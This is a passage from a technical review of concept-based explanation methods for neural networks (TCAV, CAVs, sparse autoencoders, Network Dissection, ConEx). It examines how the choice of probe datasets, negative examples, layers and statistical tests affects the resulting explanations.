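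The probes could predict many of the concepts. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² exceeded 0.75 by the tenth block, where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. In 12 of the positions with the most extreme errors, the probe favored White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish can rely on its search to handle such captures, while AlphaZero's network seems to take them into account immediately.

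McGrath and colleagues also applied NMF to look for anything their list had missed, using 36 directions per block and 720 in total. Some were easy to recognize. One in the first block showed diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could reach each square. These directions helped explain why threats had become gradually easier to read with probes over the early blocks. The network apparently needs several blocks to compute moves across the whole board.

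The AlphaZero study is a good argument for using both methods, since the probes showed where information about threats became readable and the discovered directions suggested why. But most of the directions in later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes show only correlation, so AlphaZero may not use every concept the probes could detect.

A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), used human knowledge to exclude familiar concepts, whereas people in the object detector study had kept the concepts they already knew. The researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without using labels, and kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it and a comparison with human games suggested that it was new to people. Four top grandmasters then studied puzzles that illustrated the concepts.

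### Comparing labeled and discovered directions as cones

Once researchers have both kinds of directions for a network, they need a way to compare them. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders both learn directions and give them coefficients that are never negative. The points one can reach by adding up such directions form a cone:

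cone = all points α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_kd_k, with every α at least 0

In two dimensions, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a cone that covers the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.71, −0.71).

Rocchi and colleagues propose that a good sparse autoencoder should have a cone that contains the bottleneck model's labeled directions, or comes close. For each labeled direction v, they look for the combination that minimizes

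‖v − (α₁d₁ + … + α_kd_k)‖² + λ(α₁ + … + α_k)

The second term favors combinations of only a few directions. Coverage is the total squared length of these combinations divided by the total squared length of the labeled directions. They also measured how well a linear model could predict the bottleneck's concept values from the autoencoder's coefficients, again using r². As a check, they compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones whose directions were random:

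| Network and pictures | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained | r², trained | r², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The untrained autoencoders had much higher coverage. This can happen because random directions point all over the space, so their cone can be very wide. For example, three arrows in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next, can reach every point in the plane through non-negative combinations, whatever the arrows mean. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on coverage alone. The trained autoencoders did have better r² values, although the difference was small for birds.

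Low coverage can also be misleading, because a bottleneck's directions are classifier weights, while an autoencoder's are meant to rebuild the activations. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, the best weights for detecting stripes were (1, −1). A dictionary with the two correct directions, (1, 0) for stripes and (1, 1) for brightness, has a coverage of only 1/2 for those weights even without the penalty, because the closest point in its cone is (1, 0). The r² comparison avoids this problem because it uses concept values and coefficients instead of directions.

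### Concept lists written by language models

Labels have become much easier to obtain since 2018 because other models can now supply them. *ConEx* prompts the language model GPT-4o for visual attributes of each class, such as "red shoulder patches" for the red-winged blackbird. GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, then searches pictures of that class for each attribute. For each concept that passes two filters, the method computes a difference of means from 100 outlined regions that show it and 100 that show other concepts. Researchers studying language models use machine-written example texts in a similar way.

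The process produced 3,602 concepts for ImageNet without anyone labeling pictures of a concept. In a 58-person study, participants matched highlighted regions to the right concept 72% of the time, compared with 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD. Learning the vectors from whole pictures instead of outlined regions lowered the average cosine similarity between a concept's vector and new examples of it from 0.68 to 0.59.

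In ConEx, GPT-4o suggests concepts that a person might look for in a class, without any information about the network under study. ConEx calls this automatic discovery, but the method is closer to TCAV with GPT-4o in place of the user than to ACE.

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, object that any predefined list assumes the network represents the concepts on it. They used NMF to extract 3,000 concepts from an ImageNet classifier and trained a bottleneck model on them. This model was 79.0% accurate, compared with 78.1% for a bottleneck model with a machine-written list and 80.9% for the original network. It used an average of 21 concepts per picture, while the model with the machine-written list used 4,238. Its decisions are therefore much shorter to describe, but the extracted concepts have no names.

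### What supervision remains

Pipelines like ConEx still depend on human judgment, although it is harder to see. The class names determine what the language model writes about. Cagliyan and colleagues point out that the resulting concept lists can be incomplete, or can reflect the meaning of the class name more than what the pictures show. A list for "apron" would probably include straps and pockets but might well leave out "female", which TCAV found highly relevant to that class. *ConEx* also warns that social biases in the models that supply the concepts could carry over into the explanations.

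ConEx also filters out concepts that GroundedSAM finds in fewer than 15% of the class's pictures, so, like ACE, it can discard a rare cue. The remaining concepts must overlap sufficiently with the object that the class is named after, so snow behind a husky would be dropped even if the network relied on it heavily. The researchers see the focus on meaningful attributes as a way to keep background artifacts out of explanations, but an auditor may be looking for those artifacts. Adding a second stage like ELUDE's would at least show how many of the network's answers the remaining concepts can't reproduce.

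## How far the choice of example images decides the result

A CAV depends on both the network and the pictures used to learn it. If TCAV describes the network, two people who carefully collect different pictures of the same concept should reach the same conclusion. Tests of this have gone badly enough that readers should ask which pictures produced any single TCAV score, although some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

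### One network, two sets of pictures

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues changed only the probe dataset used to explain a network. The network was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into the 365 kinds of scene in Places365. The probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 pictures, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts, so a researcher could reasonably have picked either one.

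They compared three kinds of explanation. The simplest was a logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels alone, much like the first stage of ELUDE. These were the concepts with the largest weights for three of the classes:

| Class | Using ADE20k | Using Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
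| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. This difference is a reason for caution about the Pascal results, which on their own might suggest that dogs help the network recognize cornfields. The scenes differ too. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else, while those in ADE20k show the whole room.

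The second method was Network Dissection, which labels single units with concepts. Of the 123 units that passed its threshold on both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 (69 in the supplement) received very different labels on the two datasets. For example, Unit 239 was labeled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

Such a unit might respond to both things. The supplement's argument against this is that only seven of the 69 units passed the threshold for both concepts on the same dataset. But this check is weak for rare concepts, because Network Dissection always marks the 0.5% of positions where a unit is most active. If horses covered 0.02% of a dataset's pixels, even a unit that marked every horse would have an IoU of at most 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and could not exceed the threshold. A unit that responds to both pool tables and horses could therefore get one name from each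 dataset.

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues took 32 fairly common concepts and learned one CAV for each from ADE20k and another from Pascal. They used logistic regression on the network's second-to-last layer. The table shows the most similar pair of vectors, the least similar pair, and two others:

| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
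| Box | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.086 |
| Sofa | 0.959 | 0.912 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |
| Average of all 32 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.087 |

The paper reports an average similarity of 0.078, which is the median of the 32 values listed in the supplement. This is very low. The layer has 512 activations, and two random vectors in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The two CAVs for "sofa" both recognized sofas well but were no more similar than two random vectors.

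### Whether different vectors give different explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations can be used only for images that resemble the probe dataset. For TCAV, this conclusion goes beyond what they measured, because they compared the concept activation vectors (CAVs) but not the TCAV scores, and two CAVs can point in almost unrelated directions and still give the same score.

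Suppose a layer has three activations: stripes + 3 × brightness + 3 × blur, brightness alone, and blur alone. In one probe dataset, only stripes and brightness vary, so a linear classifier can detect stripes with the weights (1, −3, 0), which form its CAV. In another, only stripes and blur vary, and the CAV becomes (1, 0, −3). Each classifier is perfect on its own dataset, yet the cosine similarity between the two CAVs is 1/10. If the gradient of the zebra score is (1, 0, 0), both CAVs give a positive sensitivity and the explanations agree. If the gradient is (1, 1, −1), the sensitivities have opposite signs, −2 and 4 before scaling.

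The two vectors differ because each classifier has to cancel a different distracting signal. Pahde and colleagues chose the difference of means to avoid this weakness. Part of the disagreement between the ADE20k and Pascal results may therefore come from using a classifier, and repeating the comparison with the difference of means would show how much.

The choice of layer makes the cosines even harder to interpret. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, point out that when no nonlinear step follows a layer, the gradient of a class score is the same for every picture, so a single CAV's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. This is the case for the second-to-last layer, where the score depends only on the sign of the dot product between the CAV and the gradient. A cosine of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, two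 CAVs that far apart would have the same sign 1 − 85/180, or 53%, of the time. Real gradients aren't random, so the scores might agree much more often, but we can't tell from the cosines alone.

A high AUC is also weak evidence that a CAV represents the intended concept, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed with CAVs for 148 objects. For each object, such as a horse, they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 pictures without horses that it wrongly labeled "horse". They then trained a second probe with those 50 pictures as the concept examples. Although none of its concept examples contained the object, the second probe recognized the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The two CAVs for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". Much of what an ordinary CAV detects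 may therefore be the object's usual surroundings.

One sofa CAV may therefore be detecting ADE20k's living rooms, and the other whatever surrounds sofas in Pascal, rather than the sofas themselves. Each AUC was measured on pictures from the same dataset as the CAV, so it can't rule this out. Testing each CAV on the other dataset's pictures would be a better check.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

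A probe dataset also determines which concepts are available. An explanation such as "bedroom, because there is a bed" assumes that beds are easier for the network to recognize than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe for each Broden concept on the activations of a ResNet-18. They scored the probes by normalized average precision, which measures how close to the top the correct images rank, adjusted as if all concepts and classes were equally rare.

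The median learnability score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 classes. In a dataset of 200 kinds of bird, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. One method explained the class "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by five concepts that were all harder to learn: toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%), countertops (12.6%), bathtubs (11.1%) and screen doors (9.6%).

Ramaswamy and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that an explanation can't be correct if its concepts are hard to learn. Training organizes a classifier's last layers around the classes, and some of the concepts had barely more than ten labeled pictures. A network could also detect a toilet in a middle layer and use that information without keeping it in an easily readable form near the output, as Huang and Chang found with counts of shapes. The low figures are a good reason to distrust CAVs for these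 concepts, but they don't show that the network ignores the concepts.

The concepts can be hard for people, too. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online workers to mark which concepts they saw in a picture and then predict which of four classes the network had chosen. One group saw ten example pictures per class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
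|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Given a choice of explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% of the workers preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers therefore recommend using no more than 32. Existing methods use far more, up to all 1,197 concepts in Broden.

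The limit is based mainly on these preferences. Predictions did not get noticeably worse between 8 and 32 concepts, and the study did not test predictions with 64. The participants also had little experience with machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. Ten example pictures worked almost as well as any list of concepts and took less time, which is a more awkward result for concept-based explanation.

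### Examples that carry a second concept

It is hard to know what a network uses to classify photographs. Nicolson and colleagues therefore built Elements, a collection of generated pictures that each contain four objects, each with a shape, a color and a texture. Every combination of two or three of these properties, such as "striped triangles", is a class. A network can be accurate on all the classes only if it represents the properties correctly.

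Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the collection. In the first, all combinations were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could have other colors. In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more alike with each version, until they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. They call this entanglement.

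Color should make no difference to the class "striped triangles". In the first version of the collection, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers, but in the second, red did too. This is understandable, because each example image for "red" contained four red objects of kinds found in the collection, and in the second version the only such objects were triangles.

Nicolson and colleagues consider the high score for red misleading. Of 5,000 test pictures, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of them correctly, so it did not need red. But every red object in this version was a triangle, so the network might have used red as extra evidence while still recognizing triangles of other colors. Perfect accuracy doesn't rule this out, but recoloring the triangles and measuring how the class score changes would test it.

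Even the first version had a milder form of the problem. An object can have only one color, and the CAVs for different colors pointed partly away from each other. The CAV for "red" therefore also meant "not green" and "not blue". In an ImageNet classifier, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the example pictures for "hedge" showed a hedge beside a path or road.

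CAVs can also encode the position of a concept. One version of Elements had a class for striped triangles in the left half of the picture. CAVs learned from examples with stripes on the left had high scores for this class, while those learned from stripes on the right often scored no higher than CAVs learned from random pictures. The influence of the examples was useful here because it revealed that the network responds differently to stripes in the two halves. But someone who didn't know that all their striped examples were on the right would have concluded that stripes don't matter.

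### How negative examples can reverse a result

The concept examples at least show the concept. The negative examples only have to lack it, which leaves an enormous choice. Schnoor and colleagues call the distribution of these pictures "rather arbitrary" and worked out how much depends on it. They treated the CAV as a random vector that changes with each draw of pictures. For the difference of means, its average and its covariance, which describes the scatter around that average, are

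average = μ⁺ − μ⁻  and  covariance = Σ⁺/n⁺ + Σ⁻/n⁻

Here μ is the average activation for each kind of picture, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and n is the number of pictures. The plus sign marks concept examples and the minus sign marks negative ones. Collecting more pictures reduces the scatter, including the sampling noise that Wenkmann and Garreau measured with random negatives, but does not change the average, which depends on the kind of negative examples the user chose.

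Apart from the length of the CAV, a picture's sensitivity is then

S = ∇h · μ⁺ − ∇h · μ⁻

The concept counts in favor of the class only if ∇h · μ⁺ is larger than ∇h · μ⁻, so the sign of the result depends on the negative examples. In the earlier invented layer, striped pictures were centered at (4, 5), random ones at (1, 1) and dotted ones at (4, 2). The third zebra picture had the gradient (−0.5, 0.2), so its product with the center is −1 for stripes, −0.3 for random pictures and −1.6 for dots. For this picture, stripes therefore count against the zebra class when the negative examples are random pictures and in favor of it when they are dotted ones.

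Schnoor and colleagues also showed that someone could choose a CAV to push the sensitivities of several classes toward whichever sign they wanted. They did this directly in the activation space of a small image classifier and described it as a worst case. Their result doesn't show that ordinary photographs could have the same effect.

In a more realistic example, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognize melanoma, with an AUC of 0.91, and looked for signs that dermatologists use, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. Experts had labeled each sign in a collection of pictures as regular or typical, irregular or atypical, or absent. The researchers learned 30 CAVs per sign from 70 pictures, first with random skin photographs as negative examples and then with pictures without the sign.

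With random negatives, the medical CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate, where chance is 50%. With "absent" negatives, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the CAVs for signs with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. "Regular vascular structures" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

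The reason is probably the shared set of negative examples. Suppose one activation shows whether blood vessels are visible and another shows how regular they are, with regular cases at (3, 1), irregular ones at (3, −1) and absent ones at (0, 0). If the absent cases are the negatives, the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels point along (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0.8. If the negatives are random pictures that lie around (3, 0), the same concept examples give (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The first pair mostly represents "blood vessels", and the second represents "regular" and "irregular". Both are legitimate contrasts, but a user who sees only the label can't tell which one the CAV represents.

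Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. The problem was hard to detect from the scores, which were similar with both kinds of negative examples and mostly agreed across layers. Irregular signs had high scores for malignant cases, as a doctor would expect. Agreement with medical knowledge was also the main evidence in the original study of diabetic retinopathy, but this example shows that CAVs of doubtful meaning can produce it too.

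### Disagreement between layers

TCAV users also have to pick a layer, and the same example pictures can give contradictory results in different layers. In Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the probes recognized crosses with over 93% accuracy in both. In the ImageNet classifier, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

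To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers where the TCAV score is above that of random CAVs − 0.5)|

If six of eight layers are above, the result is |2 × (0.75 − 0.5)|, or 0.5. A result of 1 means all layers agree on the direction, and 0 means they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 combinations of concept and class in ImageNet. If the direction in each of eight layers were a coin flip, the average would be about 0.27, so the layers usually agree. But 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ImageNet results were 0.5 or lower, which is too many to rely on a single layer.

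Some disagreement is unavoidable. Let f be the function that turns the activations of one layer into those of a later layer. A CAV u in the first layer and a CAV v in the second have the same effect if

f(a + u) = f(a) + v

for all activations a. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus one that repeats itself with period u, which is very unlikely in a real network. A single ReLU shows the difficulty. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises its output by 1, while adding 1 to an input of −3 changes nothing, so no fixed v fits both cases. CAVs from different layers therefore test somewhat different versions of a concept, and both scores can be correct.

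### Tampering with the examples

Anyone who wants a network to pass an audit has a reason to tamper with the example images. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023), Brown and Kvinge showed that small changes to the concept examples can greatly distort the results. They could make scales look much less important for recognizing snakes, or corgis look important for recognizing honeycombs. They call the small set of examples a single point of failure, since one altered set can affect every later explanation that uses it.

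The effect often carried over to other layers and to networks with different designs. Ordinary random noise also shifted the scores, so the example pictures can distort the result even without an attacker. An auditor should at least control where the pictures come from and compare the results with those from a second, independent set.

### What users can do about it

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure this, they retrained only the network's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k is the better choice for this network. Few large collections have concept labels, so researchers often have to use Broden whether or not it resembles the training data.

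Matching the example images to the training data can also make entanglement worse. The examples of red in Elements came from the same kind of pictures as the training data, so they all showed triangles. A red square would have separated red from triangle, but the network had never seen one, and its response might have been a poor guide to its normal behavior. A user has to decide whether familiar pictures or isolated concepts matter more for their question, and trying both would be sensible.

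Comparing related concepts takes less work. Nicolson and colleagues suggest computing the cosine similarities between all the CAVs and checking that they make sense, which is how they noticed the problem with blood vessels. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to separate correlated CAVs after training, starting from pattern-based ones. But if two concepts always occur together, as in the third version of Elements, the images contain no information that could distinguish them.

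The standard advice is to test several layers and report any disagreement. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead merges the CAVs from all layers into one and translates it back for each layer. For zebras in GoogLeNet, this reduced the standard deviation of the TCAV scores across layers from 0.218 to 0.019 for dots and from 0.185 to 0.042 for stripes. Stripes still scored higher than dots. But the training procedure penalizes differences between layers, so the smaller differences don't show that the new scores are more accurate. If a concept has different effects in different layers, this method would hide the differences.

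The arbitrariness of choosing negative examples is easiest to deal with when the user has a specific comparison in mind. With Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs, the result is explicitly a comparison, such as stripes against dots. A dermatologist should contrast irregular blood vessels with regular ones to find out whether the irregular ones matter more, but should use the "absent" pictures as negative examples to find out whether blood vessels matter at all.

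### Whether discovery avoids the problem

Automated discovery removes some of these choices. Matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders find directions without negative examples. ACE and CRAFT usually use images from the class they explain, so their examples already largely match the training data, as recommended.

Automated methods often still need negative examples at a later step. ACE scores its clusters with TCAV, which requires negative examples to contrast them with. Nicolson and colleagues note that their findings still apply to ACE and ICE, because both represent concepts as vectors. *ConEx* contrasts each concept with the others, so its CAV for "red shoulder patches" depends partly on which other concepts the language model listed.

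Discovery also can't separate things that always appear together. In the invented layer with one activation for wheels and one for ladders, if every picture with a wheel has an equally prominent ladder, the activations might be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (0.5, 0.5). A single direction, (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs them all exactly, so splitting it in two wouldn't improve the reconstruction. A TCAV user can at least photograph a ladder on its own and use that as an example image.

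The names given to discovered directions also depend on the pictures. The clearest evidence comes from Network Dissection, which names the network's own units. When Ramaswamy and colleagues switched the probe dataset from ADE20k to Pascal, about half of the units got a very different name, although the units had not changed. Naming an autoencoder direction by the pictures that activate it most carries the same risk. A direction that responds to both horses and pool tables will look like a horse detector if the collection has no pool tables.

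## What a concept's score should be compared with

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if neither set has a theme. Someone could train a classifier to separate 50 random photographs from 50 others and get a TCAV score for zebras. Kim and colleagues warned about this in the original TCAV paper. A score is evidence about a concept only if random pictures would rarely produce a similar score.

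The null distribution is the range of results to expect when there is nothing to find. To estimate it for TCAV, one can learn many random CAVs, each from two random sets of pictures, and record their scores. Swapping the two sets reverses the CAV. If no sensitivity is exactly zero, this turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so random scores average 0.5.

The spread of random CAVs' TCAV scores depends on the layer. Where zebra pictures have very different gradients, a random direction raises the model's zebra score for roughly half of them, so most random TCAV scores lie near 0.5. Near the end of the network the gradients are more alike, so a random direction tends to raise the zebra score for nearly all the pictures or nearly none. After the last nonlinear step, a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, and half the random CAVs score 1. A single score of 1 there is no evidence that a concept matters to the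 class, and Nicolson and colleagues don't use TCAV in such layers.

### Testing the average against 0.5

Kim and colleagues used a two-sided t-test to check whether a concept's average score, typically over 500 CAVs, differed from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

A t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the usual 5% level. Kim and colleagues halved that level to 2.5%, which raises the cutoff to about 2.2 in either direction for 500 runs.

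Suppose a concept's scores average 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and are tested against 0.5. Over 20 runs, t is 0.03/0.022, or about 1.3, which is not significant. The same effect over 500 runs gives a t of 0.03/0.0045, or about 6.7, which is highly significant. With 500 runs and this standard deviation, any average above about 0.51 is significant, so a significant result shows very little about the size of the effect.

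A more serious problem is that the t-test treats the runs as independent. Each run uses new negative examples but the same concept examples, so any peculiarity the concept examples share by chance affects all 500 CAVs. More runs therefore give a better estimate of the score for these concept examples, but they don't show whether other examples of the same concept would give a similar score.

Concept X shows how badly this can go wrong. If all zebra pictures have the same gradient at a layer, and the CAV is computed as a difference of means, the sensitivity is u − v. Here u is how far along the gradient the average of the 50 "concept" photographs lies from the average of all photographs, and v is the same quantity for the negative examples. Both vary equally from one random set to the next, so we can choose units in which each has a standard deviation of 1.

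If u is 1, an unremarkable value, the sensitivity is positive whenever v is below 1, which is true of 84% of batches. Over 500 runs, the average score is about 0.84 and t is about 21, although concept X means nothing. Another random set with u = −1 would average 0.16 and be just as significant in the other direction. In this layer, the average score of a random set is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About 57% of meaningless concepts would be significant under the t-test with 20 runs, and about 90% with 500.

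This is an extreme case, because in most layers the gradients differ between pictures. In any layer, the remedy is to compute separate scores from separate groups of concept examples and see whether they agree. Few users have enough pictures to do this well. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, a typical concept in Broden has about 50 examples.

### Comparing the score with random CAVs

Nicolson and colleagues compared each concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5. They learned 30 CAVs from the same concept examples and different random negatives, and made the random CAVs from pairs of random sets. They then applied Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads:

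t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average score, s the standard deviation and n the number of CAVs in each group. They required a p-value below 0.01, where the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two true averages were equal. Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe a similar comparison with random patches and report that ACE uses it too.

Suppose again that a concept averages 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.10, while the random CAVs average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Welch's t is only 0.5 with 30 CAVs in each group, but rises to 2.1 with 500 in each. The wide spread of the random scores makes the test harder to pass, but enough runs can make this small difference significant because the test compares two averages. A user needs to know how often a random set of pictures, also tested over 30 runs, would have an average at least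 as far from 0.5 as the concept's.

The comparison also doesn't solve the problem of shared concept examples. With 30 runs, concept X would have a mean of about 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.37, while the random CAVs would have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.50. The t value would be 3.0, so concept X would pass even at the 0.01 level.

### Shuffling the labels

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replaced the t-test with a permutation test. They pooled the concept examples with the pictures they were contrasted with, shuffled the labels, and learned a CAV from the shuffled data. After 500 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one:

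p = (number of shuffles with |shuffled score − 0.5| ≥ |real score − 0.5|) / (number of shuffles)

If the real score is 0.53 and 460 of the 500 shuffled scores are at least 0.03 away from 0.5, p is 0.92. A score of 0.95 could have a p-value of 0.004 in a middle layer, where two shuffles match it, and 0.20 in a late layer, where 100 do. Extra shuffles make the p-value more precise but don't push it toward zero. Each shuffle creates a new set of "concept" pictures, so the null distribution includes chance variation in which pictures are in the set.

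The permutation test does not check what the concept examples have in common. If every photograph of stripes also shows an animal, the real labels will matter more than shuffled ones, and "stripes" may pass because of the animals.

Pfau and colleagues also changed the score. Their method, RCAV, moves a picture's activations a fixed distance along the CAV and measures the change in the class probability. TCAV instead uses the gradient, which describes only very small changes and so can be misleading where the network's response curves. Like TCAV, RCAV then calculates the share of pictures with a positive change.

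To measure false positives, they needed concepts that GoogLeNet does not use for a class. They picked classes that seemed unrelated to the concepts, color for aprons and texture for great white sharks, and tested five layers. The table shows how often each method found a significant effect, before and after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests:

| Method | Color for aprons, before | After | Texture for sharks, before | After |
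|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCAV | 5% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| TCAV | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They then combined each scoring method with different tests, using textures and sharks without the correction. In the "random directions" row, they compared the score with those of vectors drawn at random, without pictures.

| Test | RCAV's score | TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
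| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The choice of test made the biggest difference. With RCAV's score, replacing the t-test with the permutation test lowered the rate from 93% to 13%. Pfau and colleagues explain that the t-test underestimates the variance of the null distribution, and that the null scores are not normally distributed. Random directions were a weaker control than shuffled pictures, probably because CAVs learned from real pictures tend to follow the directions in which activations vary most.

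These percentages come from very few tests. Three textures at five layers would make 15 tests, so 13% would be two tests and 60% would be nine. The tests are also not fully independent, since they use the same network, the same class and related concepts.

More importantly, nobody knows whether these are false positives. Pfau and colleagues chose the pairs because a connection seemed unlikely, and they acknowledge having no ground truth. GoogLeNet might well use a shark's smooth gray skin. The 60% in the second table makes this more plausible. A permutation test is valid for any score, so TCAV's score should have passed only about 5% of the time if the texture labels made no difference. Some of the "false positives" may be real effects, if perhaps tiny. An untrained network would have provided a known answer, but Pfau and colleagues point out that CAVs are often less accurate there, so the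 result might not carry over to trained networks.

A test that rarely finds anything will also have a low false positive rate, so Pfau and colleagues checked theirs by repeating two of the original TCAV experiments. Every result was significant under TCAV's test, while theirs accepted some layers and rejected others. Again, nobody knows which layers should have passed, so this doesn't show that their test is more accurate. TCAV's test does sometimes reject results. Kim and colleagues used it to reject a high score for dots in zebras, and Adebayo and colleagues found few false alarms from TCAV in a different setting. So although the 100% figure is good evidence that the test is flawed, it is a poor estimate of how often TCAV is wrong.

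### Checking scores on single pictures

Pfau and colleagues had firmer ground truth for single pictures, because they could change a concept in a picture and see how the prediction changed. In one dataset, they gave T-shirts a spiral texture and other clothing different textures, then gradually blended one texture into another. In the other, they raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes, so that a network could use contrast to detect cancer. They then changed the contrast of test images by an almost invisible 3%.

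They measured how often each method correctly ordered two pictures by the true effect of the change, where guessing gives 50%. For clothing, RCAV was right 64% of the time and TCAV 53%. For tissue, the main comparison gave 92% and 45%, and Pfau and colleagues conclude that TCAV's explanations of single pictures were no better than random. But their appendix shows that this comparison used the layer where TCAV did worst:

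| Layer, from early to late | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |

RCAV was clearly better in every layer, but TCAV's scores were somewhat informative in the later layers. The comparison may favor RCAV because both RCAV and the benchmark measure changes in probability, while the original TCAV uses the class score before the softmax. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to describe whole classes, so a poor ranking of individual images doesn't invalidate its scores for classes.

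The weaker results for clothing suggest a limit on any method that represents a concept as one direction. Changing the texture moved the activations in different directions for different pictures. Pfau and colleagues calculated how well the best single direction could reproduce such movements, and got 24% to 44% for textures, compared with up to 84% for contrast.

### Why more pictures may not make the score stable

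A good comparison also requires a score that doesn't change much when someone repeats the analysis. Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding random negatives makes the CAV more stable, but often not the TCAV score. They kept the concept examples fixed, increased the number of random negatives N from 10 to 300, and learned 50 CAVs at each step. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of both the CAV and a single image's sensitivity falls as 1/N.

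The score can stay unstable even with more random pictures, because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose 80 of 100 zebra pictures have clearly positive sensitivities, and the other 20 have a true sensitivity of zero. Sampling noise pushes these 20 slightly above or below zero in each run. If they all move together, which is possible because they share one CAV, the score is 1.0 in half the runs and 0.8 in the rest. More random pictures might shrink the noise tenfold, but the sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative, so the standard deviation of the score stays at 0.1.

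With enough pictures, the score will settle unless some sensitivities are exactly zero, because the sign of every other sensitivity will settle. This can take a very large number of pictures, since the noise falls only with the square root of that number. A sensitivity ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many pictures.

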